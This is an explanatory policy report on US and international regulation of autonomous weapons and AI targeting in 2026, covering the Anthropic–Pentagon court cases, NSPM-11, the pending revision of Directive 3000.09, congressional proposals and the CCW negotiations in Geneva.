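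The dispute also changed the software that people working with Maven use. In a sworn declaration in June, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind more than 2,000 munitions fired at 2,000 targets in 96 hours. An analyst who has learned what Claude tends to leave out of a summary has to start again with its replacement. The directive's requirement for a new review after software changes doesn't apply to Maven.

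### Two courts, two answers

In August a federal judge in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different rule, a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

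Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November Morse still thought a rehearing likely, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

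Neither case will settle whether a weapon may choose its own targets. If Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can still refuse to buy on Anthropic's terms. If Anthropic loses, other vendors will have more reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers.

### From approving to monitoring

At talks in Geneva in March, American diplomats refused the stricter term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Like the directive's standard, that phrase doesn't require a commander to see the targets.

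In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine. Bloomberg reported that it foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it.

The doctrine's effect on the human role depends on which actions it covers. If software redirects a drone's camera or requests another satellite picture, the operator loses little control and may gain information. If software begins attacks, the operator moves from being in the loop to being on the loop. Doctrine guides how forces plan and fight but doesn't replace the directive, so a weapon that began attacks itself would still need a senior review unless an exemption applied.

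The difference between requiring approval for every attack and letting attacks go ahead unless someone objects would matter most when there are more targets than people can check. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers have time to examine 400. If errors are spread evenly, those 400 include 40 wrong targets. If reviewers catch 30% of them under either rule, 28 are attacked. The other 600 targets wait if approval is required. If it isn't, they are attacked too, which adds 60 wrong targets and brings the total to 88.

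### NSPM-11

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year after that. The new version must fit the memorandum's general policy of speeding up AI adoption and eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while making sure that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

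The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This describes a supervisor's role, so a weapon could meet the definition without anyone approving its targets. Corrective action taken after a bad outcome also comes too late for the people at the target. The memorandum holds commanders responsible for protecting Americans' civil liberties, but it does not require a person to approve an attack.

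It also turned the Pentagon's position in the Anthropic dispute into general policy. No company may be able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The policy protects operators from a supplier switching off their software during a battle, but it also means that a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault will need the government's agreement before it can act.

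The memorandum rescinded a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from decisions on nuclear weapons.

### The missing directive

Three months after the deadline, no revised directive appears to be public, and there have been no news reports that the Pentagon issued one. The revision may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without publishing it. The 2023 text remains the policy until a new version replaces it.

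In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed official said that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive has never required a human in the loop. Senior officers made the same mistake in 2021, but it is stranger in a statement about a policy that the department was under orders to rewrite. If the new directive did require one, it would be much stricter than the old one.

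Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions to use force into law.

### What Congress proposed

By 10 June, the House and Senate armed services committees had both put provisions on the subject into their drafts of the 2027 defence bill. The House draft would require the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 so that it also covers mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The draft leaves most of the details to the Pentagon.

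The Senate committee's draft is more detailed. As Liang describes it, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would require the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses, and would write the existing senior review into law. It would also forbid the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft still encourages autonomy, urging the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

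An operator needs information, time and the power to refuse. These provisions would help with the first and third, but they set no minimum time for a decision. The records would show why software picked a target, but not necessarily how long anyone looked at it. Investigators would need that information to test a claim like the 20 seconds reported from Gaza.

The Senate draft includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, on "ultimate human responsibility". According to Just Security's comparison of six Senate bills, none fully defines meaningful human control, but Kelly's comes closest. His bill requires commanders or operators to understand the context in which a weapon works, through training and design features. This is more useful than the word "responsibility" alone, because a commander can be responsible for an attack they knew almost nothing about.

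Some ideas in the other bills are more specific:

- Senator Elissa Slotkin's would require proof that a system's error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators. This would be a real test, but it ignores the extra mistakes that come with a longer target list.
- Senator Adam Schiff's would require tests with a realistic civilian presence, which the old radar benchmarks never had.
- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous results to a person for further review. That depends on the software recognising its own uncertainty.

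In July three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes the bill's aim as ensuring that humans make the final decision on lethal force. The bill's looser wording calls for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", a supervisor who can only stop an attack might be enough.

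The same bill would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. This check would probably have worked for the Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded, since officials found the error when they went back to the original intelligence. It could have failed at Minab, where the main non-AI source was the out-of-date database entry.

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that holds hearings but doesn't write legislation, took up the subject. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the same day that witnesses had told Congress human approval might not be enough to keep control of decisions made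 with AI.

It is unclear which of these provisions survive in the final defence bill. Liang wrote in the summer that the Senate's rules faced an uncertain path through Congress, and committee approval doesn't make them law. A final bill closer to the House draft would bring targeting software under the directive but let the Pentagon decide what that requires. The Senate's version would give operators and investigators more requirements they could insist on.

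### Is target-selecting software a weapon?

The House proposal resembles one from CSIS, in which Bondar and Mande define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The agent can be inside a munition or be software that commands munitions.

The existing directive may already cover some of that software. Patriot's computers sit in a control station apart from the launchers, but the Pentagon treats all of it as one weapon system. A platform like Maven is harder to classify because it can connect to many weapons that different services bought separately.

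Bondar and Mande then go much further and say the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Taken literally, this includes a language model that summarises intelligence files, and perhaps software that schedules fuel deliveries to an airbase. These systems don't select or engage anything, so they fall outside the definition the two researchers have just proposed.

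The Just Security article on the Pentagon's definitions makes a more modest proposal. The Pentagon would keep its current categories but explain how narrow a "specific target group" must be. According to the article, "any armored vehicle" or "any hostile soldier" is probably too broad for a semi-autonomous weapon. The article also recommends that the Pentagon specify how to categorize AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

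| System | 2023 directive | Just Security's update | CSIS's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area for any enemy radar | Senior review | Senior review | Senior review |
| Drones hunting the scattered tanks of a formation that an operator chose | Unclear | The Pentagon would have to say | Unclear unless the Pentagon also defines target groups |
| Software that picks targets and orders drones to attack without approval | Arguably senior review | The Pentagon would have to say | Senior review |
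| Maven, with a person approving each target | Not covered | Not covered, unless a new category for AI agents includes it | Covered, but probably without senior review |

As the last row shows, calling Maven a weapon would change less than it seems to. If a person selects every target, the system would presumably count as semi-autonomous, and the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review. Maven would still need a legal review and have to meet the directive's standards for realistic testing and clear displays. These requirements are worthwhile, but they would have exposed the error at Minab only if testers had treated the target database as part of the weapon.

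The first of CSIS's two definitions is probably the better choice, with separate, lighter rules for software that only nominates targets. Requiring senior review of everything that might contribute to a death would overwhelm a handful of officials with paperwork on matters such as fuel schedules. But if nominating software is exempt from all rules, an army can remove most of the thought from an approval without anyone having to review the change.

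### Speed and its costs

Supporters of faster adoption argue that it would save soldiers' lives. CSIS gives the example of an American F-15E shot down over Iran in April 2026. Rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, and an uncrewed aircraft would have needed no rescue. Supporters also fear that the United States will fall behind. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth told a Senate hearing in April that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" and named targeting cycles among the things AI improves. Bondar and Mande argue that Russia learns from every attack by its autonomous drones, and that the United States can't learn as quickly by deliberating.

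This is a strong argument for experimenting sooner, which CSIS wants done in American training and exercises, but a much weaker one for removing human approval in combat. Loosening the rule on who approves a target would not fix the obstacles that Bondar and Mande describe in most detail, which are ambitious plans that take years to reach soldiers, and services and manufacturers that each build their own incompatible software.

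Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be outdated within six months. That supports the yearly review of the directive, but it also means that tests go out of date just as fast, so quick adoption needs more testing. Yet the Pentagon asked to cut the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate draft would make that office responsible for checking that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts.

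Supporters of firmer limits worry about American troops as well as civilians. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 make that a reasonable fear. He also warned that an enemy could deliberately trick a hastily fielded system into killing civilians in a country that hosts American forces, so that the country would close its bases or airspace to them. Gallego gave no example and asked whether the Pentagon had studied the danger. It isn't far-fetched, since decoys already fool recognisers in Ukraine.

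Gallego also told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to go to war, much as AI researchers had warned in their 2015 open letter.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new military headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. A memo of 30 November sets targets of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation doesn't come.

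Funding for autonomous warfare is already growing faster than the rules that govern it. The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, and roughly $54 billion was requested for it for 2027, about 240 times as much. Gallego asked in his letter, among other things, whether the group had any staff assigned to analyse civilian harm while it developed, tested and fielded its weapons. He asked for an answer by 26 June, and none has been made public.

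## Proposals to regulate autonomous weapons by use, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, the most widely supported plan for international rules has been the two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the use of the rest to certain targets, places and times. It falls between the ban campaigners first sought and the view that existing law is enough. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to draft rules within two years but left open whether the rules would be binding.

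### The Red Cross position

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, asked states for a treaty prohibiting two kinds of autonomous weapons. The first is weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and the second is weapons designed or used to attack people.

Other autonomous weapons would stay legal within a combination of limits:

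- **Target:** for example, only objects that are military by nature.
- **Scope:** how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale.
- **Setting:** for example, only places without civilians or civilian property.
- **Supervision:** people must be able to watch the weapon, intervene and switch it off in time.

A tank or a military radar is military "by nature", but a hotel is a lawful target only while troops are using it, and a bridge perhaps only when a military column is about to cross. The difference matters because, as the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026) explains, whoever activates an autonomous weapon has to judge every strike it might make before knowing what it will hit. An hour after launch, a tank will probably still be a lawful target, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again.

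Soldiers' legal status can change in seconds, when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. States don't agree on a sign for surrender. Some read a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. Unlike the argument from dignity, this argument for a ban would weaken if software could recognise surrender reliably.

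### Four weapons under the proposal

A ship's gun that shoots down missiles has to fire by itself, because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds. The gun passes most of the tests easily, because a missile is military by nature, the gun has a short range and the crew can switch it off. It can still hit the wrong target. During a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's gun shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target, though both crew members survived. The limit on setting is harder to meet, because a strict version would forbid the gun in a busy shipping lane, where the ship may need it most. The ICRC offered that limit as an example, so a treaty could relax it for defence against missiles.

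Whether the Harpy, a munition that homes on radars, meets the proposed limits on area, duration and setting depends on the order its crew receives. It fails all three if sent to search a wide, inhabited area for hours, but could pass if sent to search around a known radar in open country for ten minutes. If nobody can recall the drone, the ICRC would require it to destroy or disable itself.

A drone that seeks tanks in open country has an acceptable target and setting, and a commander can keep its search short. It could still fall under the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons because, even if its neural network does not change in flight, nobody can fully explain why it labels a particular shape a tank. A treaty that required an explanation of every detection would ban this drone even in an empty desert, but a well-tested drone could pass if the treaty required only a good knowledge of how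 it performs in conditions like those of the mission. The ICRC wants users to understand how the sensors and algorithms work and how weather or enemy deception affects them. This is closer to the second standard, but the ICRC also calls some opaque systems indiscriminate by nature.

The ICRC would ban a drone that targets people, whether in a town or anywhere else. Its owner could avoid that ban by programming the drone to target vans instead, but using it in a town would then break the ICRC's proposed limits on both targets and settings. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant to hit soldiers' converted utility trucks could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

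| Weapon | Main obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles | Civilian ships and aircraft nearby | Allowed, with care over setting |
| Radar-seeking munition | Large areas and long flights | Allowed only on a short, narrow search |
| Tank-seeking drone in open country | Software that nobody can fully explain | Depends on the meaning of "explained" |
| People-seeking drone in a town | It targets people | Banned |

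### Does the setting matter more than the hardware?

The argument for regulating by use starts from the claim that the same weapon can be fairly safe in one place and very dangerous in another.

Suppose that a tank-seeking drone mistakes 2% of the civilian vehicles it sees for tanks, and that in a thinly populated area one civilian vehicle enters each 20 square kilometres every hour. If the drone searches four square kilometres for 15 minutes, it will see an average of 0.05 civilian vehicles (4 × 0.25 ÷ 20) and attack one by mistake about once in 1,000 flights. If it searches 100 square kilometres for two hours, it will see an average of ten and attack at least one by mistake on roughly one flight in five. To make the wide search as safe as the narrow one, engineers would have to cut the error rate from 2% to about 0.01%.

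The weakness of this argument is that a setting can change after launch. Fighting drives people onto the roads, and if 50 cars full of refugees cross the small search area, the expected number of mistaken attacks rises from one in 1,000 flights to one per flight. The ICRC recognises that such changes become more likely as the area and duration grow. But even a short flight over a small area isn't safe if the commander is wrong about who is there.

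Weapons also last longer than the orders that govern their use. An army that buys a drone for the desert can later send it into a town, and an armed group that captures one may have no rules at all. This is the best reason to ban some hardware outright, as the ICRC proposes for weapons that target people. But a drone that targets tanks may need little more than new software to target people, so outsiders can find it hard to tell banned weapons from permitted ones.

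### Defensive uses and their tendency to spread

Supporters of regulation by use also argue that a total ban would lead to more deaths, and Patriot's success against ballistic missiles in 2003 supports this argument. According to the ICRC, armies typically use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and people supervise almost all of them in real time, with mines the main exception.

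Campaigners object that the range of permitted uses grows over time. The ICRC itself observes that armies are developing autonomous weapons, including loitering munitions meant for attack, for a wider range of targets and situations. The Pentagon widened its exemption for supervised defensive systems in the same way in 2023.

The campaigners' best evidence is the history of landmines, which are crude autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off. States restricted their use in 1980, then added stricter rules on fencing, monitoring and active life in 1996. A year later, most states concluded that restrictions weren't enough for anti-personnel mines and adopted a treaty banning them, but the treaty left anti-vehicle mines legal. This history counts against regulation by use alone, but it supports the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest.

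### Limits in orders and software

Regulation by use works only if armies can turn the limits into instructions. In a simple design, a planner draws a search area on a map, sets a time limit, chooses the types of target and caps the number of strikes. The weapon repeatedly checks its position against the boundary, attacks nothing outside it, and disables itself when the time runs out. Brimstone already had a search area and a self-destruct mechanism in 2005.

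A weapon can stay inside a set area only if it can track its own position. Suppose jamming cuts off a drone's satellite navigation, and its position estimate drifts by 2% of the distance flown. After 30 kilometres, the estimate could be off by 600 metres. A planner with a search area of two kilometres by two would have to leave a 600-metre margin on every side, which would shrink the usable area to 0.64 square kilometres, less than a sixth of its original size. A commander would be tempted to draw a bigger area instead.

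Inspectors also cannot easily check the limits. A government could show them a drone with a ten-minute limit and load different settings the next day. In September 2026, Turkey said that nothing in the text under discussion in Geneva should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

Supporters can reply that most of the law of war works without inspectors. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has none, and the ICRC counts it among the most successful disarmament agreements. It is an imperfect precedent because states agreed to it before any army had fielded the weapons. Investigators can sometimes check a weapon after an attack, as Ukrainian specialists did with the unencrypted memory of the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could require armies to record each weapon's settings, but the armies would still control those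 records.

### The case for existing law

According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said in September 2026 that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. Russia also claimed that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

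The ICRC gives some support to relying on existing law, because it thinks a rigorous legal review under current rules should already produce many of the limits it recommends. But states disagree about what those rules require, including whether ten strikes by one weapon in a day count as one attack or ten. If nine strikes destroy tanks in empty fields and the tenth destroys a broken-down army truck beside a school, the ten might look proportionate together, although the tenth would be hard to justify by itself. The ICRC would judge each strike separately unless they all serve a single objective, such as disabling an air defence system. A new treaty could settle the question, which is a better reason for having one than the claim that no law applies today.

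Some states also worry that their rivals won't comply. At the September meeting, Singapore's diplomat said a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most capable of making these weapons stayed out. This is a serious objection to strict limits on tank-seeking drones, because an army that accepted the limits could lose battles to one that didn't. The objection is weaker against a ban on weapons that seek people, since armies have many other ways to attack soldiers, though jamming is making some of those ways less reliable.

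Military officers also disagree. General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American military, told senators in 2017 that it wasn't reasonable to let robots decide whether to take a human life. General Chris Donahue expected all of the Maven system to become automated eventually.

### Would a supervision rule hold?

The history of these systems gives more reason to doubt human supervision than any other proposed limit. Nobody aborted the Patriot missile that hit an American jet in 2003, and people in the Holbrook laboratory experiment caught only about a third of a robot's errors.

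In the example of the tank-seeking drone, a supervisor who caught a third of its mistakes would reduce mistaken attacks in the wide search from 0.2 per flight to about 0.13. If jamming cut the link, the rate would stay at 0.2. Restricting the drone to the small area for 15 minutes would lower it to 0.001, whether or not anyone was watching. A treaty should therefore rely mainly on limits that still work when the supervisor is tired, rushed or cut off, and treat supervision as an extra precaution.

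Numerical limits also make it easier to detect when human oversight weakens. If an army increases its usual search time from 15 minutes to two hours, the change will appear in its orders, whereas a supervisor who gradually pays less attention may leave no trace.

However, human oversight could instead erode when a person sets the limits. One planner who had to draw 1,000 search areas in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, too little to find out who lives there. Even if every area were small and each flight had only a one-in-1,000 chance of a mistaken attack, 1,000 flights a day would average one such attack a day. To prevent this, a limit on scale would have to apply to the whole operation as well as to each drone.

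The two-tier approach also leaves out the systems involved in some of the worst documented failures of human review. The ICRC's 2026 paper excludes decision-support systems, so its rules for autonomous weapons wouldn't apply to Lavender in Gaza, or to Maven when people approve its targets. They also wouldn't cover most Ukrainian attack drones, because pilots choose the target before the software locks on. A treaty of this kind could limit weapons that act without approval without stopping people from approving targets in 20 seconds.

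### The talks in Geneva

Governments have mostly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 member states could add a protocol on autonomous weapons, but they decide by consensus, so any state can block it.

The talks began in 2014. In 2023 the members gave a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems three years to write "a set of elements of an instrument", but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days in that time. At its second session in 2024 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft that combined states' proposals, and the group revised it until September 2026. In March 2026, as the talks entered their last phase, he called for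 urgent progress (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had two tiers, but its prohibitions were weaker than the ICRC's. It would have banned the use of weapons whose effects people couldn't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires, but it contained no ban on targeting people.

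The draft's limits were closer to the ICRC's. States were to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and keep each weapon within a defined perimeter, but the draft set no figures. States were also to ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy or disable itself, so a weapon that nobody could deactivate might comply. They were to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but the draft named no method. Its central standard, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", is nearly as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

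### Votes in New York and the statement of the 42

The UN General Assembly can't impose a treaty, but no single country can block its resolutions. Its disarmament committee, in which every member state has a vote, considered autonomous weapons three years in a row.

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against |
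| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against |

The full UN General Assembly adopted the 2023 resolution by 152 votes to 4 and the 2024 resolution by 166 to 3. Small changes in the totals don't mean much because attendance varies. The important change came in 2025, when the United States joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus in opposing that year's resolution. Support for a treaty is lower than the vote totals suggest, because a government can vote for more discussion without wanting binding rules.

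In September 2025, 42 CCW members told the experts' meeting in Geneva that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes their statement as a highlight of the session. According to the group's position in the United Nations' *Working paper* (2025), the 42 included France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, Britain, India or Israel. By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). They included 66 CCW members, just over half the membership, but a single member's objection can block negotiations in the CCW.

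### What the experts agreed, and what they deleted

The draft became weaker as the deadline approached. By July 2026 it no longer restricted attacks to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC had found that restriction in earlier versions, and in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) it called for restoring it and for banning weapons triggered by the presence of people. The ICRC also urged states to keep a requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

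The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, Brazil complained that the report no longer required reliability, predictability or traceability, and that it did not recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Austria said a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the head of Stop Killer Robots had accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

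Diplomats disagreed about whether the report still followed the two-tier approach. France and Spain said it did, while Cuba listed the approach among the things the report lacked. France and Spain were right about the structure, since the report contains both prohibitions and regulations. But neither of the ICRC's new prohibitions remained in the form it wanted, so the report mostly prohibits what is already illegal. Turkey insisted that even the word "must" in the text only restated existing obligations.

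The report did include an agreed description of an autonomous weapon, which the talks had failed to reach for a decade. The description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its makers intended. The chair explained that a weapon counts as autonomous if it is sent to find any member of a class of targets, but not if it is sent against a particular formation that people have identified. The Pentagon makes almost the same distinction with its term "specific target group", and both leave it unclear how to treat a formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

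### Four military powers

**The United States** praised the experts' report but opposed a binding treaty. At the September meeting it asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings and voluntary exchanges of national practice, and wanted the group to explain how existing law applies. Clarifying the law, especially what counts as one attack, could help, but voluntary exchanges wouldn't stop anyone from widening the permitted uses.

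Russia also wanted discussions to continue, but only within the CCW, where it has a veto. In its statement, it rejected new limits more plainly than the United States did.

**China** said it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. It has also proposed a two-tier approach. In a 2022 working paper, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal systems that, among other things, nobody can stop once they start and that can learn beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon. If a weapon must have all of these features to be unacceptable, adding a way to stop it would make it acceptable.

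**Britain** welcomed the report and wanted a new mandate that would preserve the consensus, but its statement didn't ask for a binding treaty. Since 2022 its policy has been to reject weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That policy is close to the draft's language, but Britain didn't join the 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the draft.

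### The decision of 21 November 2026

The CCW's members met in November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules.

After a week of talks, the members gave the experts two years to draft rules, which NPR reported could be legally binding or optional. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to Reuters, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the official wording is that the group will "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028.

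Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The decision goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts now have to work towards an agreement instead of a list of elements for one. But it doesn't restore anything deleted in September, and the same countries can block the result in 2028.

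Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for landmines in 1997 after the CCW had only restricted them. They could then include the ban on targeting people and numerical limits on area and time without needing Russian or American consent. South Africa, India and South Korea have warned against splitting the talks. A separate treaty would probably set stricter rules for the countries that joined but leave out some of the armies already using or developing these weapons.
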